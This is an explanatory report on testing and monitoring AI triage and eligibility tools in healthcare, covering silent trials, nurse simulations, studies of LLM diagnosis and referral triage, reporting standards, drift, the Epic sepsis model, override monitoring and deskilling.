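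The department needs results from both the silent trial and the simulation to decide whether to launch. Suppose the silent trial covers 10,000 visits with 200 critically ill patients, and the software rates 30 of them too low. Nurses alone would recognise 18 of those 30, but only about 11 after seeing the wrong suggestion, so the software causes about 7 more misses. It rates the other 170 correctly. If nurses alone would miss 34 of these and the software's advice corrects 24 of the misses, the department recognises about 17 more critically ill patients than it would without the software. To estimate how many misses the software corrects, the simulation must include correct suggestions for patients whom nurses tend to underrate.

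This estimate assumes that nurses respond to suggestions in real use as they did in the simulation. If wrong suggestions are rarer than one in five, nurses may check less, and the software would then cause more than seven extra misses.

### Who decides what the right level was

Each of these tests needs a correct answer for every case, but people seldom all agree on how urgent a case is. A large dataset does not solve this. UCSF's *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (2024) describes a study that used records of 251,000 emergency visits to compare GPT-4's assessments with Emergency Severity Index levels. Using that many records nearly eliminates chance error, but not the mistakes that triage nurses share. Outcomes could be used as the correct answers instead, but they depend on the care patients receive.

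As in the Lille study, a panel of experts can instead judge each case from what staff knew on arrival. The more the experts disagree, the less precisely anyone can score the software. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) used such a panel to test 23 language models in July 2026. A rheumatologist invented 20 GP referral letters, and the task was to choose one of five waiting times for each, from within a day to within 12 months.

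Four rheumatologists first rated the 20 letters separately. All four chose the same category for only 10 letters, although their ratings were within one category of each other for 18. They then agreed on a reference answer for each letter, accepting either of two neighbouring categories for eight of them.

The best models matched the reference on 18 of 20 letters. Roberts describes this as comparable to the agreement among the rheumatologists, any two of whom gave the same answer 68% of the time. But the two figures were calculated differently. The study accepted either of two answers from the models on eight letters, and it did not score each rheumatologist against the reference in the same way. With only 20 letters, a score of 18 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 70% to 97%, and the top scorers among the 23 models were probably partly lucky.

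Every model rated each letter three times with each of two prompts, for a total of 2,760 ratings. A model's answer for a letter counted as correct if at least two of the three ratings matched the reference. A clinic that ran the model only once would sometimes get the rating that differed from the other two. The repeats also used the same wording each time, so they don't show whether a model would give the same answer if another GP had described the same patient.

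The longer prompt gave detailed instructions and examples of conditions for each category. Smaller and cheaper models caught up when given this prompt, and the typical spread in accuracy between models fell from about 12 percentage points to about 5. However, 17 letters shared a diagnostic concept with an example in the prompt. For five of these, the closest example pointed to the wrong category, and Roberts argues that the examples therefore cannot have revealed the answers. The example may still have pointed to the right category for up to 12 letters, so accuracy might improve less on letters about less typical conditions.

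The prompt also instructed the models to ignore pain severity and the psychological and social effects of the illness. A clinic that copied the prompt would be adopting a policy about who should wait. A woman whose osteoarthritis keeps her awake and out of work would wait up to a year, however accurate the model was.

### Should referral triage be automated first?

Roberts argues that this kind of work should be automated first because it is high-volume, repetitive and rule-based, and involves no treatment. There is a good case for relieving specialists of it, since letters take up time they could spend with patients, and human triage is also unreliable. In one earlier series that Roberts cites, the urgency rating changed after consultation in almost half of cases, and about one in six truly urgent patients had been rated too low based on the letter. However, some of those letters may have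 lacked the decisive fact, which a language model could not have supplied.

Four specialists using the same definitions agreed on only half of the letters, which makes it harder to accept that rules govern the work. Sorting the letters can also have serious consequences for patients. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, can threaten a person's sight, and someone whose letter is marked routine waits at home, where no nurse can see them deteriorate.

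Some models under-triaged letters even with the longer prompt. Roberts therefore recommends setting the software to lean towards over-triage, having clinicians review the most urgent categories, and continuously auditing under-triage. The clinicians' review would mainly catch letters that the model rated too urgent. Nobody would have to read the letters rated routine, so the audit would have to find any that were wrongly rated in time.

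A safer first use would leave the rheumatologists in charge of triage and have the software flag letters it rates as more urgent than they did. This would save no time at first, but it would show how often the rheumatologists and the software each miss something on real letters. Roberts also calls for a test on consecutive real referrals before clinical use. The evidence so far supports running that test but does not yet show that a clinic can stop reading the letters.

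### Real records from a Boston emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the records of 76 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and asked for possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

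| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. Its lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available and a second opinion could be most useful. But o1 was right for only nine more patients than the better physician, and the two scorers gave the same mark to just 54% of the lists.

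The earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the triage data given to the model and physicians included the nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis and assigned urgency level. The experiment therefore tested whether o1 could diagnose patients after a nurse had triaged them, not whether it could do the triage itself. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go, rather than the exact diagnosis.

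All the patients in the sample were later admitted, so the study cannot show how often o1 would have raised a false alarm about someone who could safely go home. The two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, and emergency physicians might have done better at the first stage.

A text-only comparison also leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. A nurse can see that a man is grey, hear that he cannot finish a sentence, or ask him another question. The physicians in the study had only the text, so they could not observe or question the patients as they would at work. The model benefited from any observation the nurse had put in her note, and a system used without a nurse's note might do much worse.

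For triage, the most useful measure is whether the list of possible diagnoses includes the dangerous ones. In a separate experiment with invented cases, the preview version of o1 typically included 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly better than doctors or the older GPT-4. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the researchers did not analyse which patients the model made errors on. These might be mainly elderly people or those with unusual symptoms, and 76 cases would be too few to tell.

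### Why results expire

EUSEM's *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025), a press release from the European emergency medicine congress, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the Boston paper, which appeared seven months later. It describes a test in Vilnius in which 44 nurses, six doctors and ChatGPT 3.5, a much older model than the one in the Boston paper, sorted published case reports into the five Manchester categories. ChatGPT was right in 50.4% of cases, nurses in 65.5% and doctors in 70.6%.

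ChatGPT 3.5 put 29% of cases in the most urgent category and 4% in the two least urgent. For both nurses and doctors, the figures were 9% and 41%. Rating so many cases as urgent would make it harder for a department to decide whom to see first. The press release also says that ChatGPT identified life-threatening cases better than nurses did, citing a specificity of 27.8% against 8.3%. These cannot be specificities in the usual sense, because a specificity of 8.3% would mean that nurses had put nearly all the less urgent cases in the top category, and they put only 9% of all cases there.

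The Vilnius and Boston results don't conflict, because one study tested judgments of urgency and the other tested diagnosis, using different models and cases. Because of these differences, comparing the results also doesn't show how much language models improved. Neither study tested a model that a hospital would buy today. Newer models had already replaced the version of o1 used in most of the Boston experiments when the paper came out.

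An update can also change which patients the software gets wrong. Suppose the old version misrates 100 of 1,000 test cases and the new version misrates only 80, but the old version rated 50 of those 80 correctly. Nurses who had learned to double-check the old version's ratings of elderly patients who had fallen would have no reason to expect the new mistakes.

A hospital should record the exact model version and prompt that it tested, and require the vendor to announce changes. It can rerun a stored set of cases after every update and run a short silent trial after larger ones. If the screen or the pattern of errors has changed, it should also repeat the simulation with nurses. The hospital must keep the stored cases secret, because a vendor that tunes its model to them can raise the score without making triage safer.

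### What the standards ask about users

Researchers and reviewers can use three documents for much of this. TRIPOD+AI, the checklist by Collins and colleagues, has 27 main items for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers should state who will use the model and at what point in a patient's care. If people have to judge the correct answer, as they do with urgency, researchers should describe those people's qualifications and demographics. They should also explain any thresholds and report the model's performance for important groups of patients.

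The checklist requires researchers who develop a model to say what expertise its users need and whether users have to handle its inputs. It does not require this of researchers who only test an existing model, although the users at a new hospital may have different training. Because the checklist is a guide to reporting, a paper can follow every item and still describe a poor model.

PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models. It has 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it. The questions cover the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. For example, reviewers check whether each input would be available when staff need the prediction,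 as *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains. None of these areas concerns what staff do with the output, so a model can pass PROBAST+AI even if nurses would follow all its mistakes.

DECIDE-AI deals with users most directly. It is a reporting guideline, developed with the help of 151 experts, for the first small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (including how people understand and use the system) and preparation for larger trials. But a hospital that first considers human factors at this stage will discover automation bias only once the system is in use on patients. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* similarly says that researchers in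 cancer treatment should not wait until they have established a model's accuracy to document how clinicians review and override its recommendations.

### Testing eligibility tools

The same order of tests works for eligibility tools, including those with fixed rules. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System*, for example, describes applying DECIDE-AI to a rule-based system for managing the blood thinner warfarin.

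A system with fixed rules can be tested on every possible result, which a language model cannot. In Australia's home-care system, 49 possible independence scores, 37 needs-met scores and a yes or no for compounding factors give 3,626 combinations. A computer could compare all of them with the published table in seconds. Testers would have to check separately how answers are converted into scores, where mistakes like the Arkansas coding errors could occur. A perfect result would show only that the program follows the rules, not that level 4 pays for enough care.

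To test whether the levels are right, an agency needs a measure of need that does not come from the tool itself, and there is usually no agreed one. An emergency department can at least see within hours whether a patient needed intensive care. For the 82-year-old woman who asks for home care, each candidate has a weakness:

| Possible measure of need | Weakness |
|---|---|
| An assessor's recommendation | Assessors differ, and may recommend what they expect the budget to allow |
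| Hours of care she later uses | She cannot use hours that nobody funds |
| Falls, hospital stays or a move to a nursing home | They may take months, and good care prevents them |
| Tasks she still cannot do safely after three months | It requires another visit and an agreed list of tasks |

The last measure is probably the most useful, because it is close to the programme's purpose. Clinicians, older people and carers could agree on the list before the test, and it might include washing, eating, taking medicines and getting to the toilet at night. If 30 of 100 people at level 4 still could not wash safely after three months, compared with 5 of 100 at level 5, the agency would have reason to examine the boundary between the levels. It would also have to check whether the 30 had received the care their budgets were meant to buy, since a shortage of local care workers would produce the same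 result.

A silent trial is easier here than in an emergency department. Assessors could keep setting support levels while the algorithm calculated its own, much like the parallel run that Taylor Fry considered prudent in Australia. The agency could then visit people whose two results differed by two or more levels to find out which was closer to their needs. Meanwhile, anyone given a lower level by the algorithm would still receive the support set by the assessor.

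Insurers have a clearer standard, because a plan or a law sets the conditions for coverage. Evaluators testing software that predicts the length of nursing-home stays should therefore ask independent clinicians on which day each patient stopped meeting those conditions. Comparing the predictions with past stays is cheaper, but insurers may have ended some of those stays too early.

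## Trials and monitoring in live use

Once a tool goes live, staff see its results and act on them, so a hospital can measure the effect on patients. But it also becomes harder to tell what would have happened without the tool.

### Three emergency departments, before and after

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied a machine-learned tool at three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States. Across 174,648 visits, they compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after.

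*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on costs, describes how the tool works. It uses information known on arrival, such as age, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems, to predict critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2 on the Emergency Severity Index. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short written explanation within seconds, and makes the final decision on the level.

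| Level chosen by the nurse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Patients in level 3 tend to wait longest, while those in levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, reports that nurses also recognised more of the patients who later needed critical care. High-urgency patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

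A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, such as the change of season. The first launch was on 19 May 2021 and the last on 4 April 2023, so for both, the "before" period covers the winter and the "after" period the summer. The first "before" period was also a pandemic winter, when many people avoided emergency departments. Patients who need intensive care often wait for a bed, and hospitals have more free beds when fewer patients have flu or Covid. This could explain part of the two-hour gain.

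The patients may also have been less ill after the launches. Visits rose by 7,840, but the number of patients in levels 1 and 2 barely changed. If all the extra visits were for minor problems, levels 4 and 5 would have grown to about 30% of visits without any change in how nurses triaged. That growth would account for more than half of the observed rise, and patients with minor problems also tend to leave sooner. But the extra visits would not explain why nearly 4,500 fewer patients were in level 3, so the tool probably did change nurses' choices.

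The staggered launches allow a better comparison, between departments that already had the tool and departments that did not have it yet, over the same months. Choosing the launch order at random would have strengthened this comparison.

Whether the tool caused the changes also matters to a hospital's finances. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher, estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs stay fixed regardless of patient numbers, but by only $0.9 million if each visit costs the same. Both estimates assume that the tool caused the extra visits, and the researchers acknowledge that any remaining confounding would affect the results. A hospital that believes the larger figure has a financial reason to keep using the tool even if it starts to under-triage, so the people who monitor safety should not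 also be responsible for revenue.

### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who often agreed generally identified patients' outcomes better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse than the tool alone.

The high-agreement nurses must have disagreed with the tool in some of the right cases, because a nurse who accepted every recommendation would do only as well as the tool. Their results therefore do not show that nurses should defer more.

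The pattern could arise even among nurses who never look at the screen. Suppose each patient is either urgent or not, the tool is right in 80% of cases, and its errors are independent of the nurses'. A nurse who is right in 85% of cases will agree with the tool 71% of the time, and a nurse who is right in 65% of cases will agree with it 59% of the time. The nurse who outperforms the tool therefore agrees with it more often than the nurse who does worse than it, although the tool has influenced neither.

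Taylor and colleagues recognise this problem. In a passage quoted in the news article, they write that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support, the tool). Comparing each nurse's performance before and after the launch would help. If the high-agreement nurses were already better before it, skill explains at least part of the difference. If they improved more than the others, the tool probably helped them, although nurses who welcome a new tool may also be those trying hardest to improve.

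### The trial in Istanbul

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that seems to avoid these weaknesses. According to the paper, a computer randomly assigned 18,000 adults at a public hospital in Istanbul to one of three triage systems between 10 October and 1 November 2024. The systems were the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester system and Infermedica, a commercial tool that asks adaptive questions about symptoms, consults a curated medical knowledge base and recommends a triage category.

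| Outcome | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Triage errors that affected treatment | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |
| Legal issues within six months | 0.83% | 1.93% | 2.90% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| "Poor risk" patients | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

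The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%). If that were true, hospitals should stop using the Manchester system immediately.

The number of deaths is the first reason for doubt. Boğa gives the percentages only in a chart, but a confidence interval that narrow requires a lot of deaths. Working backwards from the odds ratios gives roughly 385 deaths among the 6,000 Manchester patients (6.4%), 250 with the Emergency Severity Index and 155 with Infermedica. The trial had excluded patients who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment. A recent study of emergency and hospitalised patients at four American health systems had no such exclusion, yet only between 0.4% and 1.6% of adults died in hospital. The roughly 230 more deaths in the Manchester group than in the Infermedica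 group would also have to come mainly from a different triage category and a wait about 20 minutes longer, in patients who were stable when they arrived.

The proportion of "poor risk" patients differed by ten percentage points between groups of 6,000, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. Boğa defined poor risk by vital signs and symptoms, in the same way for all three systems, so random assignment should have spread these patients evenly. Either the Manchester patients really were sicker, in which case the randomisation failed, or the triage system influenced the risk rating. The definition also includes patients who need immediate treatment, whom the trial was supposed to exclude.

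Other figures do not fit together:

- Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group. One error in 300 is 0.33%, so no whole number of errors gives 0.93%. The nearest possible results are about 3 errors with Infermedica and 8 with Manchester, a difference that could easily be chance.
- The satisfaction table lists 6,000 patients per group, although only 12,800 of the 18,000 answered the survey. No Infermedica patient gave a score below 8, and no Manchester patient gave one above 8.
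- Patients aged 76 to 85 were almost as numerous as those aged 26 to 35, although there are far fewer of them in the population. The age groups add up to 17,746 patients.
- The average waits are within 0.1 minutes of 15, 25 and 35, which is unusually regular for hospital records.

The description of the method is also unclear. Boğa excluded people who came more than once during the study. Nobody could have known this at a patient's first visit, so at least part of the selection must have happened afterwards. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection, and waived consent because patients received only standard care. But the hospital's standard was a three-colour system, which none of the three groups used. Boğa repeatedly calls the design observational and warns against causal conclusions.

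None of this shows how the figures arose. The trial is not a sound basis for choosing a triage system until independent researchers can check the patient-level data.

Patients competing for the same doctors would have been a problem even in a flawless version of the trial. If Infermedica patients went to the front of the queue, Manchester patients would wait longer, and the gap between the two groups would overstate what the whole department could gain. Randomising entire shifts or hospitals avoids this, but a clear answer then requires many more shifts or hospitals. The field still lacks such evidence. Ashour and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of 2025 and concluded that good discrimination does not establish better outcomes for patients. They call for prospective studies at several hospitals.

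### Why performance changes after launch

A good result at launch can become out of date within months, a problem known as drift. The mix of patients may change, for example when a nearby hospital closes its maternity unit and pregnant women with chest pain start to arrive at a department whose model was trained on few such cases. If a hospital renames "short of breath" as "breathing difficulty" in its list of complaints, a model that relies on the old wording may treat these patients as having no breathing problem. A vendor's update can also alter the results without any change on the screen.

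*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after hospitals cancelled planned operations because of Covid in spring 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Many of the remaining patients were sicker, so the extra alerts were not necessarily wrong, but staff had to respond to them when the pandemic was already straining hospitals.

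A tool can also appear to become less accurate when it works. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would need intensive care if staff treated them as usual. Because of the flag, they get treatment earlier and only 15 need it. The records then show a positive predictive value of 15% instead of 30%. A manager might respond by raising the threshold for flagging patients, and some would lose the early treatment that had kept them well. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will also underestimate the risk to such patients, much as in the earlier example of the man with the allergic reaction.

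Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Staff watch patients with a high triage level more closely and so are more likely to move them to intensive care, which then seems to confirm that the level was right.

A department can limit both effects by recording treatments as well as outcomes, and by having nurses record their own triage level for a random tenth of patients before they see the tool's suggestion. The suggestion still affects those patients' outcomes once it appears. Hiding it entirely would solve that, but few hospitals would withhold a tool they believed was saving lives.

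### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a model in live use concerns sepsis rather than triage. Epic, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it, many without first testing it on their own patients.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but found only a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from other evaluations that range from 0.47, slightly worse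 than chance, to 0.83.

One likely fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert after that point adds little.

Those results are for a model that Epic has since replaced. The second version, released in 2022, uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four health systems.

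| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but even at its best positive predictive value, about three in four patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. The health system that needed a threshold of 14 would have missed more of its patients with sepsis if it had used 37.

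The improved model is also little help at the triage desk. Epic advises ignoring its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, because they vary too much. The researchers therefore had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients already met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, when a triage nurse would see them.

The study's definition of sepsis also complicates the comparison. A patient counted as a case only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs had begun to fail. An alert that prompts these orders can therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as a case. It can also lead to early treatment that protects the organs, which makes a correct alert look false. Staff saw the second version's alerts during the study, while the first version ran silently, so these effects could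 have distorted the comparison in either direction. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the launch, which suggests any distortion was modest.

According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic says that studies in clinical settings have found better outcomes with its model. The four-site validation measured prediction, not outcomes, so it neither supports nor contradicts that claim. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Evidence of the first version's weaknesses has been public for five years, and a replacement has been available for almost four.

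### A monitoring scheme

A department that sees 200 patients a day could monitor a triage tool with the measures below. The illustrative numbers are based on the assumptions used in the earlier examples, that 2% of patients are critically ill and that the software rates 15% of those patients too low.

| Measure | How to collect it | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical cases | Find patients with a low level who needed intensive care or emergency surgery, or died, within 72 hours | 28 or more in four weeks |
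| Errors by group | Repeat the count by age, sex, ethnicity and need for an interpreter | A group does clearly worse than the rest |
| Overrides | Record who changed the level, and whether up or down | A sudden change, or a nurse far from her colleagues |
| Review time | Measure from the suggestion's appearance to the nurse's decision | Many difficult cases accepted within seconds |
| Planted cases | Give staff fictional patients with wrong suggestions | Staff catch fewer than they did at launch |
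| Inputs | Log missing, late or impossible values | A sudden rise |

The department should keep separate counts of missed cases in which the software suggested too low a level and those in which the nurse's final level was too low. If the first count rises but the second does not, nurses are catching the software's errors and may be working harder to do so. Patients who go home need particular attention, because one who dies there or goes to another hospital will look like a success unless someone links the records.

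The limit of 28 allows for chance variation. About 112 critically ill patients arrive in four weeks, and the software is expected to rate about 17 of them too low. The count would reach 28 by chance in fewer than one in 100 four-week periods. If the software's miss rate doubled to 30%, the count would reach 28 in about nine periods out of ten. Monitoring smaller groups takes much longer. If 20 in every 10,000 visits are by critically ill patients who need an interpreter, the department needs a year of data to estimate the software's sensitivity for them to within about eight percentage points.

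Override records should show which nurse made each change and whether it raised or lowered the urgency level. If two nurses each change 8% of levels, one always raising the urgency and the other always lowering it, only the second adds to the risk of missed emergencies. Managers should be slow to judge individuals, because where nurses change 2% of levels on average, about one in eight would make no changes in 100 cases by chance alone.

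Planted cases test whether staff are still checking. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A department must never attach a deliberately wrong triage level to a real patient, so it would need to use fictional patients in short practice sessions, which staff will probably recognise as tests. Insurers and referral clinics can run a better test by adding invented files to the ordinary queue and removing them before anyone acts on the decision.

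Where the result is binding, as with Australia's home-care level, an agency has no overrides to count. It can still ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, even if the answer does not affect the client's funding. This would restore some of the information lost by banning overrides.

Before launch, when nobody yet has a stake in keeping the tool, the department also needs to write a rule for switching it off. The rule should name a person on every shift who can do this without asking the vendor or a committee. A serious technical fault, such as reading Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, should trigger an immediate shutdown, because four weeks is too long to wait. If a fault affects only one group of patients, for example if an update causes errors for children, the department could turn off suggestions for that group alone. Staff need to know which method to use while the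 tool is off. After a repair, the tool should run silently before staff see its results again.

### When overrides become rarer

If nurses change 10% of the tool's suggestions in the first month and 5% a year later, the tool may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking. The table shows 1,000 suggestions in each situation.

| | First month | Better tool | Less careful staff |
|---|---|---|---|
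| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions that nurses changed | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Right suggestions that nurses changed | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final levels | 80 | 40 | 90 |

The last two columns have the same override rate, but one has more than twice as many errors as the other. To find out which column describes it, the department can have experienced clinicians review a random 200 of the accepted suggestions, using only what was known on arrival and without seeing the suggested level. They should find about 4 wrong levels if the tool has improved and about 15 if the staff have become less careful. The department can also use planted cases, since nurses would still catch 60% of wrong suggestions if the tool has improved but only 30% if they have become less careful.

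Both explanations can be true, because people tend to check a reliable tool less. Overrides may also fall because patients have become easier to triage, or because a new screen prompts nurses to give a written reason for overriding. If the new screen is the cause, nurses who record their own triage level before seeing the tool's will disagree with it as often as before, but will more often accept the tool's level.

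### What appeals can show

Insurers and public agencies often learn about errors through appeals, and critics sometimes quote the share of appeals that succeed as though it were the error rate, as with the 90% figure in the lawsuit over nH Predict. The few people who appeal may be very different from everyone else, so that share may not match the error rate across all decisions.

The table shows two insurers with identical appeal records. Each refuses 10,000 requests, 12% of the patients appeal, and half of those appeals succeed. Of the appealed refusals, reviewers at both insurers reverse 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones.

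| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 600 | 600 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 600 | 600 |
| Refusals reversed | 600 | 600 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% |
| True error rate | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | 400 | 4,400 |

At insurer A, patients with a good case are much more likely to appeal. At insurer B, the decision to appeal is unrelated to the merits, perhaps because it depends on whether a patient has a relative who can handle the paperwork. The reversal rate is not enough to tell these situations apart. A rise in the number of appeals, like the one in Australia, is just as ambiguous, since more people may have heard that they can appeal.

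An independent clinician could estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong by reviewing a sample of 200 from each insurer. About 9 would be wrong at insurer A and about 100 at insurer B. Appeals are still useful for finding particular faults. Twenty successful appeals from people with the same illness are a good reason to check how the software handles that illness, whatever the overall error rate.

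### Skill loss

Switching a tool off is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. The most direct evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. After its introduction, doctors used AI in some examinations and not in others. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

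Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies done without AI (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully when there were none. But this is another before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. If the AI helps at all, something other than skill loss probably lowered detection as well, such as a change in the patients. The study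 also cannot show whether the effect lasts, or whether a few weeks without AI would reverse it.

Triage may be affected less, because a nurse still has to talk to the patient and take measurements whatever the software suggests, or more, because a nurse who misses an emergency seldom has a second look at the same pictures. Older nurses could lose skill by using the tool, and nurses who train with it from their first day may never acquire that skill.

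The levels that nurses record first for a random tenth of patients can serve as an early warning. If these become less accurate over the years while the final levels stay accurate, nurses are depending on the tool more than they used to. The department could then schedule regular shifts without it, but would have to put an extra nurse at the desk because patients would lose the tool's help.
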